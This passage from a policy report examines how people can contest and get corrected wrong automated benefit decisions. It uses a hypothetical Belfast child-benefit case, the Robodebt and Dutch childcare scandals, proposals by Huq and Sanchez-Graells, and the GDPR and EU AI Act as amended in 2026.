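ALTAI's definition also calls for redundancy, alternative systems and alternative procedures. For the cleaner, the most useful of these is the payroll check, because it uses a different source from the travel records.

In the example of 1,000 flagged families, 380 have left and 620 have not. Suppose payroll records show recent wages for 450 of those who stayed and for 20 of those who left but kept a UK job. If the agency drops these 470 cases, it has to write to only 530 families, of whom 360 have left. The check raises the share of correct flags from 38% to 68%, but it lets 20 ineligible families through.

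It also leaves 170 families who stayed but have no recent wages on record, perhaps because they are self-employed or care for a disabled child full time. The agency needs a manual route for them. A caseworker could telephone them, or ask the school whether the children still attend. Claimants without internet access also need this route, because they can't submit proof through an online form.

The agency must also be able to run the service with the tool switched off. This is easy for the travel check, because the only immediate result is that some wrong payments continue, but much harder for a tool that handles every new claim. If the tool processes 2,000 claims a day and staff can manage 400 without it, a five-day shutdown leaves 8,000 families waiting.

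The agency should decide beforehand how to handle claims if it has to switch the tool off. Staff could start with families who have no other income, while the agency pays part of each remaining claim in advance and checks it later. A practice day every few months would show whether staff can still decide claims without the software. An agency that has never practised this may keep a faulty tool running because it can't process claims without it.

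A backup depends on the staff who operate it, as HMRC found with its payroll check. The National Audit Office recommends that when HMRC lacks the resources to carry out a scheme as planned, it should reassess the risks, costs and benefits before deciding whether to go ahead.

### Contestability by design

Contestability is the degree to which people can challenge a decision about them and have it changed. The legal scholar Marco Almada (2019), in *Human intervention in automated decision-making*, argues for "contestability by design", under which developers treat contestability as a requirement at every stage of a system's life. He says a right to human intervention is not enough, because people may lack the information they need to use it and the human who intervenes may add their own biases.

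Almada also wants people to be able to influence a system before it makes any decisions, for example through a representative group of those it will affect. This could have helped the cleaner more than any appeal. If the agency had described its plan to ten parents in Belfast, one of them would probably have mentioned Dublin airport.

However, consultation can miss problems. A group of ten parents might not include anyone who is self-employed, and they can't foresee every error in a database they have never seen. An agency needs both early advice and a way to correct the mistakes that remain.

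Kars Alfrink and colleagues combined ideas from earlier research in a framework of five system features and six development practices. The features are built-in safeguards, control over decisions, explanations, ways to request human review, and tools for outside scrutiny. The practices range from checks before development to oversight by third parties. *Contestable Camera Cars* (2023) acknowledges that nobody had validated the framework and that it lacked guidance and examples practitioners could readily apply. Lyons and colleagues likewise acknowledge that their list of questions came from the lead author's experience in government and from brainstorming.

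There are good arguments for most of the nine steps, but much less evidence about which of them get wrong decisions corrected. Yurrita et al., in research on contestable AI in the public sector, describe most earlier work as theoretical. *Towards Effective Human Intervention in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (Yurrita, Verma and colleagues, 2025) examines how the set-up of the decision-makers affects whether people subject to a decision consider it fair. Perceived fairness matters because people who expect unfair treatment may not appeal, but the cleaner could consider the process fair and still not get her £270.

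An agency could test whether giving people the specific reason they were flagged helps them correct the error. It could take 1,000 people whom the tool has flagged but a separate check has shown to be eligible, and send half of them a general letter and half a letter with the specific reason. It would keep paying all of them and count how many in each group responded within 30 days with evidence that would have cleared them. If 60% did so after the general letter and 70% after the specific one, the difference would be very unlikely to be due to chance. The agency could compare the results for people with disabilities or limited English in the same way, provided the groups were large enough.

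### Should software decide the first appeal?

Many of the Australian submissions expected reviews of AI decisions to look like reviews of human ones. Several asked for a human reviewer, and one argued that everybody has the right to a final decision by a person. But some said that human reviewers get tired or complacent, may be biased, and can't easily handle large numbers of cases. National Australia Bank added that decisions may be hard to reproduce when a human remakes them. Only a few submissions considered an appeal to another AI system.

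Speed is the best argument for automating redress. If the agency receives 10,000 objections a year and staff spend half an hour on each, they need 5,000 hours. If software can compare each objection with payroll and school records and restart 6,000 payments immediately, staff need 2,000 hours for the remaining 4,000 objections, and the cleaner may have her money back the same afternoon.

The software can also turn people away. It might reject the cleaner's payslip because the photograph was blurred, and she might give up before reaching a person. And it can't handle an argument its designers didn't expect.

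The agency can get most of the benefit without this risk by letting the software accept objections but never reject them. Any case it can't accept should go to an official automatically, without the family having to fill in a second form. The software would restart some payments by mistake, so staff should check a random sample. If 2% of the 6,000 were wrong, the agency would be paying 120 families who weren't entitled to the money, but it could correct those decisions later.

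This arrangement suits questions that can be settled by checking records, such as whether a parent still works in Belfast. It is less suitable when the claimant asks for mercy or an exception, because no database shows whether the agency should grant it.

### How much should the agency disclose?

An appeal can be pointless if people cannot find out how the decision was made. The school district in Houston, Texas, rated teachers with a statistical system and ended some contracts partly on the basis of the scores. The company behind the system refused to release its code or method because they were trade secrets. Twelve teachers and their union successfully argued in court that they had too little information to challenge the decisions meaningfully, as Lyons and colleagues recount.

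But agencies also have a legitimate reason to keep some things secret. If the benefits agency publishes that it flags claimants who don't return within eight weeks, a parent who has moved to Spain could book a cheap flight home and never take it, and the booking might look like a return.

The conflict is smaller than it first appears. The cleaner needs to know that the agency has no record of her return, but she doesn't need to know the eight-week threshold. Telling her about the missing record doesn't help anyone fake a payslip, which is a further advantage of the case-specific information that Galetta and Hofmann prefer. Full technical descriptions can also expose trade or state secrets.

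To help decide whether to publish a rule, an agency can ask whether people could change the fact it checks without becoming eligible. An income limit is safe to publish, because a claimant can meet it only by having a low income or by lying about it. Publishing a rule that flags suspiciously round numbers would let a dishonest claimant avoid it by writing £1,013 instead of £1,000. The agency can withhold this rule from claimants and still show it to the independent reviewer, who can check that the agency applied it properly.

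The hardest case is a flag that rests entirely on something secret, such as a device that a fraud ring has also used. Revealing this may warn the ring, but a claimant who only borrowed a library computer can't defend herself unless the agency does so. The agency should keep paying her while it investigates, until it has a fact it can disclose. *HMRC reinstates 17,000 frozen Child Benefit cases after checks error*, published by Civil Service World, quotes a speaker who said such a signal "should only be the start of an enquiry".

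## Why are individual appeals not enough?

The cleaner in Belfast got her money back because she objected. Other parents who flew home through Dublin may have lost their payments for the same reason but not complained, and her successful appeal does not help them.

### How many errors do appeals correct?

Suppose a tool leads an agency to make 10,000 wrong decisions. If 10% of the people affected appeal and 80% of those appeals succeed, the agency corrects 800 decisions and leaves 9,200 uncorrected. A tribunal that never made a mistake would correct only 200 more. Doubling the share of people who appeal, with the success rate still at 80%, would correct 800 more.

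Real appeal rates can be much lower. Carney (2026) calculates in *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission* that only about one in 2,000 of the wrong decisions in Australia's Robodebt scheme reached an outside tribunal. Kyrou (2024) counts 431 tribunal decisions that questioned the scheme's method and about 114 that accepted it in *Mechanisms in the ART Bill to Thwart Robodebt-type Maladministration*, so roughly 79% went against the department. At those rates, five of the 10,000 people would reach the tribunal and four would win.

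Kyrou's figures add up to 545 decisions, which would put the rate closer to one in 1,500. Both estimates leave out people who persuaded the department to change its decision. Nobody knows how many did, because the department had not labelled Robodebt cases and could not feasibly search all its internal reviews by hand.

### How Robodebt created debts

Australian benefits depend on what a person earns each fortnight, but employers reported income to the tax office for longer periods, often a whole year. Robodebt divided the reported total evenly across the fortnights.

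Suppose a student earns A$1,000 a fortnight for half the year and receives a benefit for the other half, when she has no work. Her employer reports A$13,000 for the year, which the software averages to A$500 for each of 26 fortnights. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$150 a fortnight, the software calculates an overpayment of A$175 for each of the 13 fortnights when she had no work. It produces a debt of A$2,275, although she declared her income correctly and owes nothing.

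According to the overview by the Royal Commission into Robodebt, republished in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), officials before the scheme selected about 20,000 files a year with large differences between tax records and declared income. They read each file, contacted the person and, if necessary, asked the employer for details. From September 2016, the Department of Human Services sent 20,000 letters a week telling people to explain the difference online. If they didn't reply, or the department didn't accept their explanation, the software averaged their income and raised a debt, to which it could add a 10% penalty.

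Recipients had to disprove debts based on income from as long as five years earlier, but the department's website had advised them to keep payslips for only six months, and some employers had gone out of business. Many letters went to old addresses, and officials deliberately left the compliance division's telephone number off the letters so that people would have to reply online.

People who replied could also be given a false debt. Some confirmed the annual figure because it was correct, without warning that the department would average it. By 27 January 2017, 99,404 people had debts based on averaging, or 76% of those who had been through the online process.

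The department had good reason to expect this. In 2014 it found that just over 95% of debts calculated by averaging differed from the manual calculation, according to the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023). Lawyers at the Department of Social Services had also warned that averaging might not comply with the law. The 2015 Cabinet proposal did not mention averaging and stated that the way officials assessed income would not change.

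### How the department lost appeals and carried on

In March 2017, Terry Carney, a legal scholar who was then a tribunal member, ruled that averaged income could not prove a debt. The department did not appeal. It corrected the debt in that case but kept averaging other people's income.

The department treated later defeats the same way. Carney counts about 210 rulings that the scheme was unlawful or mathematically wrong, and the department appealed against none of them. The tribunal did not publish its first-level decisions, so other recipients and their lawyers could not use them. An appeal to the second level would usually have led to a public ruling. Kyrou recounts that in May 2018 an official advised against an appeal because it would put averaging "squarely into the public arena".

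Two people then took the government to the Federal Court. In the first case, the department recalculated the debt as zero, hoping to end the proceedings without a ruling. The second case was settled in November 2019 with a declaration that averaged tax data could not establish a debt. Shortly before the settlement was formalised, and 32 months after Carney's ruling, the minister announced that the department would stop raising debts from averaged data alone.

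In May 2020, facing a class action, the government promised to refund or cancel every debt based wholly or partly on averaging. It returned A$746 million to about 381,000 people. According to Carney, Robodebt produced 794,000 false debts against 526,000 people, and the government repaid or wrote off A$1.751 billion. In June 2026 the Federal Court approved another A$475 million in compensation.

The tribunal mostly identified the error correctly. Redress failed because the department could treat each ruling as a problem with one person's debt.

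### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax authority paid childcare benefits in advance and later checked whether parents had been entitled to them. Parents had to pay part of the childcare cost themselves. If they could not prove they had paid their full share, the authority demanded the whole year's benefit back. A parent who received €10,000 and could not prove she had paid €100 of her own share might have to repay all €10,000.

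From 2013 the authority also used a self-learning model to score applications for risk. Officials examined the highest-scoring applications, but according to Amnesty International they were not told why a score was high. One of the model's indicators was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. In 2020 the Dutch Data Protection Authority found this use of nationality unlawful and discriminatory.

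Other parents came under suspicion because the authority was investigating their childcare agency, not because of the model. In 2017 the National Ombudsman examined one such investigation and recommended compensation for more than 200 families. The authority did not pay the compensation at the time.

Parents who went to court usually lost. The highest administrative court accepted the all-or-nothing rule until October 2019, when it ruled that the law allowed smaller repayments. A parliamentary committee concluded in December 2020 that the authorities had violated basic principles of the rule of law, and it criticised the tax authority, ministers, parliament and the courts. The government resigned the following month.

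Compensation has been slow. The government promised €30,000 to each recognised victim, but parents had to apply and officials had to assess each application. Nearly 70,000 people applied, and officials recognised more than 40,000 as victims. In 2025, thousands were still waiting for a decision on losses above the standard payment. In February 2024, a second parliamentary inquiry warned that a similar scandal could happen again.

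### Was the software to blame?

The two scandals failed people at similar points:

| Safeguard | Robodebt | Dutch childcare benefits |
|---|---|---|
| Human check | The department removed it from most cases | Officials saw a high score without the reason for it |
| Evidence | Recipients had to disprove the debt | Parents had to prove every payment |
| Appeal | The tribunal usually cancelled the debt, but only for that person | The highest court upheld the harsh rule for years |
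| Response to warnings | The department didn't apply the rulings to other people | The authority didn't act on the Ombudsman's advice |
| Repair | Refunds for the whole group, from 2020 | Individual applications, with long delays |

To separate a failure of the tool from a failure of law or policy, one can ask what would have happened if the software had worked perfectly. Robodebt's software sometimes deleted income that people had declared, and it counted earnings twice when it failed to match an employer's name. Correcting these faults would have removed some false debts, but the student would still have received hers, because the software was supposed to average her income.

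Officials could have made the same mistake without the software. In 2015 the department ran a manual version of the scheme that also relied on the tax data when people didn't respond. Automation mattered because it let the department repeat the mistake thousands of times a week.

In the Dutch case, a better model would have changed which parents the authority investigated, but not how much it demanded they repay. With a fairer repayment rule, the damage would have been smaller, but the scoring would still have discriminated. The authority needed to correct both the model and the rule. Using nationality in the model was itself a policy decision.

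An appeal can correct a misapplied rule, but it offers much less protection if the court accepts the rule itself. The Dutch parents needed a change in the law or in how judges read it.

### Australia after Robodebt

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that government departments tell people when they automate decisions, give them a clear way to seek review and let independent experts examine the algorithms. It also asked the government to consider creating a body to audit automated decisions. The Australian Government accepted 56 recommendations, fully or in principle. It rejected the Commission's call to end the automatic secrecy of Cabinet documents, so the details of a future scheme could stay hidden, as Robodebt's did.

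A new Administrative Review Tribunal replaced the old one in 2024. Kyrou, the judge who became its president, describes five changes in the law that created it:

- Its leaders must identify systemic problems and report them to ministers and agencies.
- A senior panel can issue guidance that other members have to take into account.
- A revived Administrative Review Council can investigate problems across government.
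- The tribunal can compel an agency to attend a hearing.
- It must publish decisions with important consequences for law or policy.

Kyrou believes these powers would have led the tribunal to act against Robodebt by March 2017. They would certainly have made Carney's ruling harder to suppress. But Kyrou concedes that the department could have avoided a ruling by the senior panel by offering to settle, much as it did in the Federal Court.

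Carney thinks the reforms work well for people who reach the tribunal but do too little for everyone else. The tribunal can report only problems that appear in its cases, and very few people appeal. Once it reports a problem, the agency has three months to report what it has done about it. At Robodebt's pace, the agency could send another 260,000 letters in that time. Carney also points out that the courts stopped Robodebt because it was unlawful. A lawful scheme that made equally serious factual mistakes might last longer.

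The new tribunal's first referral to the Council concerned how officials assigned earnings to fortnights. The Council declined to hold an inquiry, but officials had already suspended recovery of the affected debts. This response was faster than the response to Robodebt.

A different error lasted more than two years. Until April 2022, Australian law required officials to reduce or cancel payments to job seekers who repeatedly missed obligations, such as appointments, without a reasonable excuse. Parliament then let officials choose whether to do so, which required them to consider the person's circumstances first, but the computer system continued to cancel payments automatically.

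The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) found that 964 people had lost their payments unlawfully. The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations paused these cancellations in July 2024, but the system cancelled another 45 people's payments under a related provision. Neither the agencies' quality checks nor the tribunal had found the error. To raise it in an appeal, a job seeker would have had to know that the law had changed and that nobody had used the new discretion.

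The Ombudsman asked the agencies to plan for correcting errors on a large scale, not only case by case. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Fairness in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) then examined how they were remedying the cancellations. In the *Secretary's statement in response to Ombudsman’s report* (2025), DEWR accepted the recommendations that applied to it. The Point (2026) reports A$44 million in funding to fix the system, most of it for human decision-makers.

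IDM's *Automated Decisions Breached Law for Thousands* says DEWR is reviewing each case and arranging compensation. Reviewing every case is practical for 964 people, but spending an hour on each of Robodebt's 794,000 debts would have occupied about 500 officials for a year. Waiting for people to claim compensation isn't a reliable alternative, as the title of the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Government agencies unfair and unreasonable in administering financial remedies* (2026) suggests.

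### Huq's right to a well-calibrated decision

The legal scholar Aziz Huq would put less weight on appeals. In his Psyche essay *When a machine does you wrong, what should you do*, he argues that people who appeal are an unrepresentative sample of those the system has wronged. Some of them may not have been wronged at all.

Huq's example is the use of data to predict International Baccalaureate and UK A-level grades during the COVID-19 pandemic. Wealthier families had more time, money and confidence to challenge a disappointing grade. If the method already favoured students at wealthy schools, appeals would raise some of their grades further. Appeals would not correct grades that were too high, because nobody appeals against those.

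Appeals can increase the number of mistakes. Suppose an agency wrongly refuses to pay 10,000 people and correctly refuses to pay 90,000, and 10% of each group appeal. Officials accept 80% of the 1,000 justified appeals and 10% of the 9,000 unjustified ones. They correct 800 mistakes but make 900 new ones. If only 2% of the correctly refused people appealed, officials would make 180 new mistakes, and appeals would reduce the total. The overall effect also depends on whether wrongly refusing a person does more harm than wrongly paying one.

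Huq cites decades of research in which human review made the results of simple algorithms worse, but his own example of a bad system is more favourable to human review. Between 2013 and 2015, software called MiDAS labelled 40,195 unemployment claims in Michigan as fraudulent, and about 85% of the labels were false. When officials worked with the software, about 44% were false. Huq calls this not much better than flipping a coin, but that is too harsh. If 5% of claims were fraudulent, 95% of the accusations made by flipping a coin would be false.

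Huq proposes a right to a "well-calibrated instrument". An auditor or ombudsman would ask whether the tool makes too many mistakes, whether vulnerable groups suffer more of them, and whether its designers can justify their choices given the best technology available. This is broader than the statistical meaning of calibration, under which about 30% of the claims that a tool rates as 30% likely to be irregular really are.

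At the benefits agency, random checks of flagged and unflagged claims would cover people who would never have complained. If the tool wrongly flagged 12% of single parents and 4% of couples, the auditor could require a correction even if no single parent had appealed.

### What an audit leaves undone

An audit of 1,000 claims might show that 5% of an agency's decisions are wrong. It would identify the 50 wrong decisions in the sample but not the thousands outside it. A mother whose payment has stopped needs someone to look at her case now, because improving the model next year won't help her pay this month's rent.

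A person who appeals may know something an auditor doesn't. A statistical audit could miss a new problem that affects 30 people, while one of them could explain it in a telephone call. Where the law gives an official discretion, an auditor may have no correct answer to compare with the decision.

Robodebt shows that an agency can ignore or mislead an auditor too. In 2014 the department's own analysis compared averaged debts with manual ones, which is close to what Huq wants, but the scheme went ahead. The Commonwealth Ombudsman investigated in 2017 and reported that the system raised accurate debts from the information available, but officials had misled his office about the legal advice. Ministers cited his report in the scheme's defence for years afterwards.

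Huq is right that complaints can't measure how often a tool fails. But his solution depends on auditors who can obtain the agency's documents, understand the law and force a change. It also needs a step that connects the audit's findings to the people affected.

### Correcting decisions without waiting for complaints

The legal scholar Albert Sanchez-Graells proposes that a public authority alerted to possible harm from an AI system would have to stop using the system and put matters right for everyone affected, without waiting for individual claims. It would also have to report the problem to an independent licensing body, which would check whether other authorities used similar systems. Those authorities would have to help undo the damage.

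He first argues that an official who misunderstands a rule can decide only so many cases before someone appeals successfully, while one choice about software can affect hundreds of thousands of people almost at once. If they all appeal, they may overwhelm the courts. Other offices can also spread the damage by using the result, as the housing office did when it cut the cleaner's rent support.

Sanchez-Graells would make this duty part of the right to good administration in EU law, which would require new legislation. He would also require public authorities to get a licence before using such a system. The authority would have to show that it could switch the system off and that it kept adequate records of what the system had done.

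Suppose the agency's travel check has stopped 8,000 child benefit claims. After the cleaner's appeal, the agency could correct the others as follows:

| Step | What the agency does | Record it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Define the error | Identifies missing returns through Dublin as the cause | The reason her appeal succeeded |
| Stop the harm | Stops ending payments on this ground | A separate switch for each rule |
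| Search | Finds 3,000 stopped claims with a departure from Northern Ireland and no return | The data and rule version behind every decision |
| Check another source | Finds recent local wages or school attendance for 2,600 families | Payroll and school records |
| Repair | Restarts those payments, sends the arrears and notifies other offices | Amounts, bank details and a list of offices that received the result |
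| Contact the rest | Asks the other 400 families for evidence and pays them meanwhile | Current addresses and telephone numbers |
| Test the search | Reads a random sample of the other 5,000 stopped claims | A complete list of decisions, including those nobody appealed |

If all 3,000 families were eligible, appeals at the rates in the first example would have restored payments to 240 of them. The search restores payments to 2,600 before any of the other 400 families has to write a letter.

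The last step matters because the first search may be too narrow. Suppose the agency reads 300 of the remaining 5,000 claims and finds six eligible families. That suggests about 100 among the 5,000, although the true number could be from about 40 to more than 200. If several of the six came home by ferry, the agency can next search for other families who took that route.

Robodebt shows how difficult it is to find everyone affected by an error without the right records. When the Royal Commission asked how many cases had reached the tribunal, officials had to inspect debt files by hand and look for suspicious runs of identical fortnightly earnings. A field marked "income averaged" would have let them find the cases with a database search. The department could have used the same field in March 2017 to find everyone affected by Carney's ruling.

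Keeping records to identify affected people conflicts with deleting those records once individual appeals have closed. Some Robodebt refunds concerned income earned a decade earlier, in 2010. An agency could delete payslips and travel details sooner but keep the rule version, result, amount and reason, which together would identify most affected people.

### How a mass correction can go wrong

A search can leave people out if the agency defines the error too narrowly. The Dutch government first arranged compensation for about 300 parents affected by one investigation, although the authority had treated others similarly. The agency should publish its search criteria and let people who think the error affected them come forward.

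A group remedy can also include too many people. Australia refunded every debt that was based on averaging, and some of those people had probably been overpaid. This was still better than recalculating each debt, because the debts had no legal basis and recalculation would have kept everybody waiting. If the Belfast search restarted payments to a few families who had emigrated, the agency could correct those decisions later.

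Software should not use the same shortcut to take money away. While searching for underpaid families, the agency may find some it seems to have overpaid. Automatically billing them all could create another Robodebt. Those families need notice, reasons and a chance to reply before anyone changes their payments.

The search may also repeat the original mistake if it relies on the travel data alone, so the people who check the results should use another source and include someone who didn't design the search.

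Software can't correct some errors on its own. It can identify the 964 job seekers whose payments the Australian system cancelled, but it can't calculate what an official would have decided after considering their circumstances. DEWR could restore all the payments at once, or have officials reconsider each case and pay people in the meantime. Reconsidering each case preserves the discretion parliament gave officials, but it takes longer and depends on evidence from years ago.

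Sanchez-Graells's requirement to suspend the system after notice of possible harm could itself cause harm. If one complaint shut down software that approves thousands of valid claims a day, the families making those claims would have to wait. It would be safer to suspend only the harmful action, such as cutting off payments, and to set a short deadline for investigating whether the problem affects more people.

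The agency has a financial reason to decide that an error found in one appeal does not affect other people. The Australian department reduced one debt to zero to try to avoid a court ruling that would have applied to hundreds of thousands of others. An independent body should therefore be able to order a search for other affected people and check the results, even if the agency has already settled with the person who complained.

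## What does the law require?

The law already requires some of these safeguards. In the EU, the main rules come from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which governs the use of personal data, and the AI Act, which regulates AI systems according to the risk they pose. Neither expressly requires an agency that has corrected one wrong decision to look for others like it.

### Decisions that software makes alone

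Since May 2018, Article 22 of the GDPR has given people the right not to be subject to a decision based "solely" on automated processing if the decision has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. Stopping a family's benefit would have such an effect. There are exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, that the person has explicitly agreed to, or that a law authorises. Public bodies mostly rely on the last exception, and the law they rely on must contain suitable safeguards. According to the Court of Justice of the EU, these include at least the right to have a person intervene, to give one's own view and to contest the decision.

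The Court's SCHUFA ruling of December 2023 made it harder for an agency to avoid Article 22 by having an official approve every result. A lender had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, gave her a poor score. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied the score and that the lender made the decision. The Court held that producing the score was an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. If only the lender's refusal had counted as a decision, neither company would have had to explain the result, because SCHUFA would not have decided anything and the lender didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

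If a benefits agency in an EU country buys risk scores from a company, and its officials stop almost every claim with a high score, each score may count as an automated decision, even though an official signs the letter. The Court set no threshold, so it is unclear whether following 80% of the scores would be enough. It also did not consider a case where the tool and the official belong to the same organisation. But if the software automatically holds a payment until a caseworker is free, no official has taken part in the hold, and a month without income is arguably a significant effect.

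In February 2025 the Court explained what people can find out about such decisions. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, a mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit check. The Court ruled that the customer was entitled to an intelligible explanation of how the check had used their data to reach the result. A complex formula would not be enough, but an explanation of how different data would have changed the outcome might be. The agency could write to a parent in the cleaner's position, "If our records had shown a return flight, the program would not have flagged your claim."

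An organisation that considers part of the explanation a trade secret has to show it to the data protection authority or the court, which then decides how much the person may see. A national law can't simply exclude trade secrets from the right.

### Oversight, intervention and review

EU laws give people several different jobs in checking software. Sebastian Schwemer and Ida Koivisto distinguish them in Verfassungsblog's *A Warm Body in the Loop* (2025):

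| Job | When it happens | EU rule | In a case like the cleaner's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oversight | While the system is in use | AI Act, Article 14 | An official notices that many of the people flagged left from Belfast |
| Intervention | When an automated decision goes wrong | GDPR, Article 22 | An official takes over her case from the software |
| Review | After the decision, when someone complains | Digital Services Act, Article 20, for online platforms | A second official considers her appeal |

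An agency can do one of these jobs well and neglect the others. For example, an attentive overseer doesn't help the cleaner if nobody has the power to reopen her case.

Schwemer and Koivisto think Article 14 of the AI Act assumes almost superhuman abilities in the people who have to monitor a system, interpret it and decide when to stop it. They say the GDPR does not make clear why human intervention makes an automated decision legitimate, or whether it is enough for someone to be present. They add that review may come too late to prevent harm, and that requiring a person only at that stage implies that software may do everything before it.

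Schwemer and Koivisto suggest that the EU define the three terms once and use them consistently. An agency would then know which of these jobs the law requires it to staff. They acknowledge that common definitions would not settle when people should be involved, or whether their involvement works.

### Who owes what under the AI Act

Most of the AI Act's duties concern high-risk systems. Annex III lists high-risk uses, including tools that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for essential benefits, or to reduce, stop or reclaim them. It also covers uses in policing, asylum, education and employment. The Act distinguishes the provider, which develops a system, from the deployer, which uses it. A benefits agency that buys its flagging software is a deployer, and one that builds its own is both provider and deployer.

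| Article | Who has the duty | Who benefits | What the duty is |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | Provider | The deployer's overseers | Design the system so that people can oversee it effectively |
| 26 | Deployer | Its overseers and the people affected | Choose suitable overseers, monitor the system, keep logs and tell people about its use |
| 27 | Public bodies and some companies | People whose rights are at risk | Assess the effects on fundamental rights before first use |
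| 85 | The authority that enforces the Act | Anyone who suspects a breach | Accept complaints and take them into account |
| 86 | Deployer | A person adversely affected by a decision | Explain the AI's role and the main elements of the decision |

The current wording of the European Commission's *Article 14* requires that overseers be able to understand the system's limits, interpret and override its output, and stop the system safely. Like the expert group's definitions, the article concerns overseers' ability to do these things, not whether they do them.

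Article 14 requires two people to verify a match separately only when a system identifies people remotely by their faces or other biometric data. But the EU or a national government can exempt police, border and asylum authorities if it considers the requirement disproportionate, so the rule may not apply to an arrest like the one in Detroit.

Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the "necessary competence, training and authority" and to give them support, according to Springlex's *Article 26 Obligations of deployers of high-risk AI systems*. These requirements resemble several of the EDPS's conditions for effective review. The wording doesn't mention time, but an agency that gives caseworkers one minute for each file could hardly claim to support them.

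The assessment under Article 27 must identify who the system could harm and how. It must also describe the human oversight and what the agency will do if the harm occurs, including its arrangements for complaints. The agency sends the results to the enforcement authority. The duty also applies to private organisations that provide public services, and the European Commission's *Recital 96* gives education, healthcare, social services and housing as examples.

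### Tools that the high-risk rules leave out

Some tools that can harm people are not on the list. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the AI omnibus, warns that biased tools for assessing permit applications can restrict people's rights, but gives them as an example of systems outside the high-risk category. The amended Act does not require public bodies to look for bias in these tools, though it allows them to use sensitive data, such as ethnicity, to do so if this is strictly necessary.

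The Act also covers only AI. Its recitals exclude software that just carries out rules written entirely by people. Robodebt's averaging and the imagined travel check would probably not count as AI, so an agency could repeat Robodebt without breaching the AI Act. Article 22 of the GDPR, by contrast, applies to automated decisions whatever kind of software makes them.

### What the omnibus changed

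The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, and the omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the deadline. Its recitals explain that technical standards were late and that governments had been slow to set up the national authorities. The dates, which Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) also sets out, are now:

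| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2026 | Articles 85 and 86, with most of the Act |
| 2 December 2027 | Articles 14, 26 and 27 for systems in Annex III, 16 months later than planned |
| 2 August 2028 | The high-risk rules for AI in regulated products such as medical devices, a year later than planned |
| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for public authorities' high-risk systems that were already in use before the rules applied |

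An agency that introduced its benefit tool in 2025 and doesn't change the design has no duty under Article 14 or 26 until 2030, and it could use the tool on millions of claims before then. A public body that significantly redesigns an existing system after the rules begin to apply has to comply sooner.

It is harder to say when the right to an explanation takes effect. The omnibus did not postpone Article 86, and Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* confirms that obligations the omnibus did not specifically address keep their dates. However, the right applies only to high-risk systems, and Article 6, which defines them, does not apply until December 2027. An agency could argue that no system is legally high-risk yet. A claimant could reply that the European Commission's *Article 86* refers to systems "listed in Annex III", which is already public. An agency with an old tool has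 a second argument, because the Act exempts operators of unchanged systems until 2030. Until a court settles these questions, claimants should also ask for an explanation under the GDPR.

The omnibus also made smaller changes that affect reviewers and redress:

- **Training.** Organisations previously had to ensure that staff who work with AI understood it sufficiently. They now have to take measures to support that understanding, but don't have to guarantee any particular level. The stricter duty to choose competent overseers for high-risk systems remains.
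- **Impact assessments.** An agency can reuse relevant parts of its data protection assessment. The EU's AI Office will provide a questionnaire.
- **Guidance.** The Commission has to issue guidelines on deployers' duties, with particular attention to local public authorities.
- **Outside scrutiny.** Equality bodies and similar organisations now request documents kept under the Act from the enforcement authority. They keep any power they have under other laws to ask an agency directly.

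The omnibus did not change the wording of Articles 14, 26, 85 or 86, and it did not amend the GDPR. The Commission proposed rewording Article 22 of the GDPR in a separate bill in November 2025.

### Automation bias as a legal term

Article 14 of the AI Act requires providers to deliver high-risk systems in a way that enables overseers to "remain aware" of automation bias. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) write that this appears to be the first EU rule to name a cognitive bias. They found no explanation of why the Act singles out automation bias when overseers are also prone to others, such as looking for evidence that confirms what they already believe.

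Their main objection is that the duty falls on the wrong organisation, or at least on only one of two. The software provider can design a clear screen and put a warning in the manual, but the agency decides how many files a caseworker has to close each day and whether anyone gets into trouble for disagreeing with the tool. These conditions also cause automation bias, yet Article 14 makes only the provider responsible for awareness of it. Article 26 partly addresses this, because an agency can't give staff real authority while discouraging them from using it.

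Laux and Ruschemeier also fear that providers will treat the duty as a notice requirement. The company could show "Remember that this system can be wrong" on every file and argue that it had complied. Laux and Ruschemeier would interpret Article 14 as requiring measures that make bias less likely. That reading fits the article's aim of effective oversight, but the words "remain aware" support the provider's argument. The Joint Research Centre's experiment suggests that a warning may not be enough to reduce bias.

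Breaches would be hard to prove. If a caseworker accepts one wrong flag, the cause might be automation bias, carelessness or an honest misreading of a bank statement. An authority would need many decisions and an independent finding of the right answer in each. An agency could supply this evidence by planting test cases, but the Act doesn't expressly require it to.

To protect itself, a provider could also show so many warnings about possible errors that caseworkers may reject correct advice, harming the agency and its claimants. Laux and Ruschemeier want the technical standards for the Act to refer to current research on how people work with AI, and both providers and deployers to be held to those standards. The delay gives the standards bodies time to add these references.

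### How much redress by design does the Act require?

A benefits agency can compare its legal duties with the steps that got the cleaner her money back. The table assumes that the agency's tool is a high-risk AI system and that all the rules apply.

| Step | AI Act | Other EU or national law |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | The agency must tell people that it uses the system on them | The GDPR requires notice of solely automated decisions |
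| Reasons | An explanation on request | The GDPR gives a similar right for solely automated decisions |
| Record | Automatic logs, which the agency must keep for at least six months | The GDPR limits how long it may keep personal data |
| Objection | The impact assessment must describe how people can complain | National appeal procedures |
| Continued payment | Nothing | Depends on national law |
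| Fresh decision | Nothing | Human intervention under the GDPR, or a national appeal |
| Correction of records | Nothing | The GDPR requires the agency to correct data and normally to tell recipients |
| Repayment and compensation | Nothing | National law on arrears, and compensation for breaches of the GDPR |
| Report to the owner | The agency must monitor the system, inform the provider and suspend use if it poses a serious enough risk | National audit rules |
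| Search for others affected | Nothing express | Nothing express in the GDPR |

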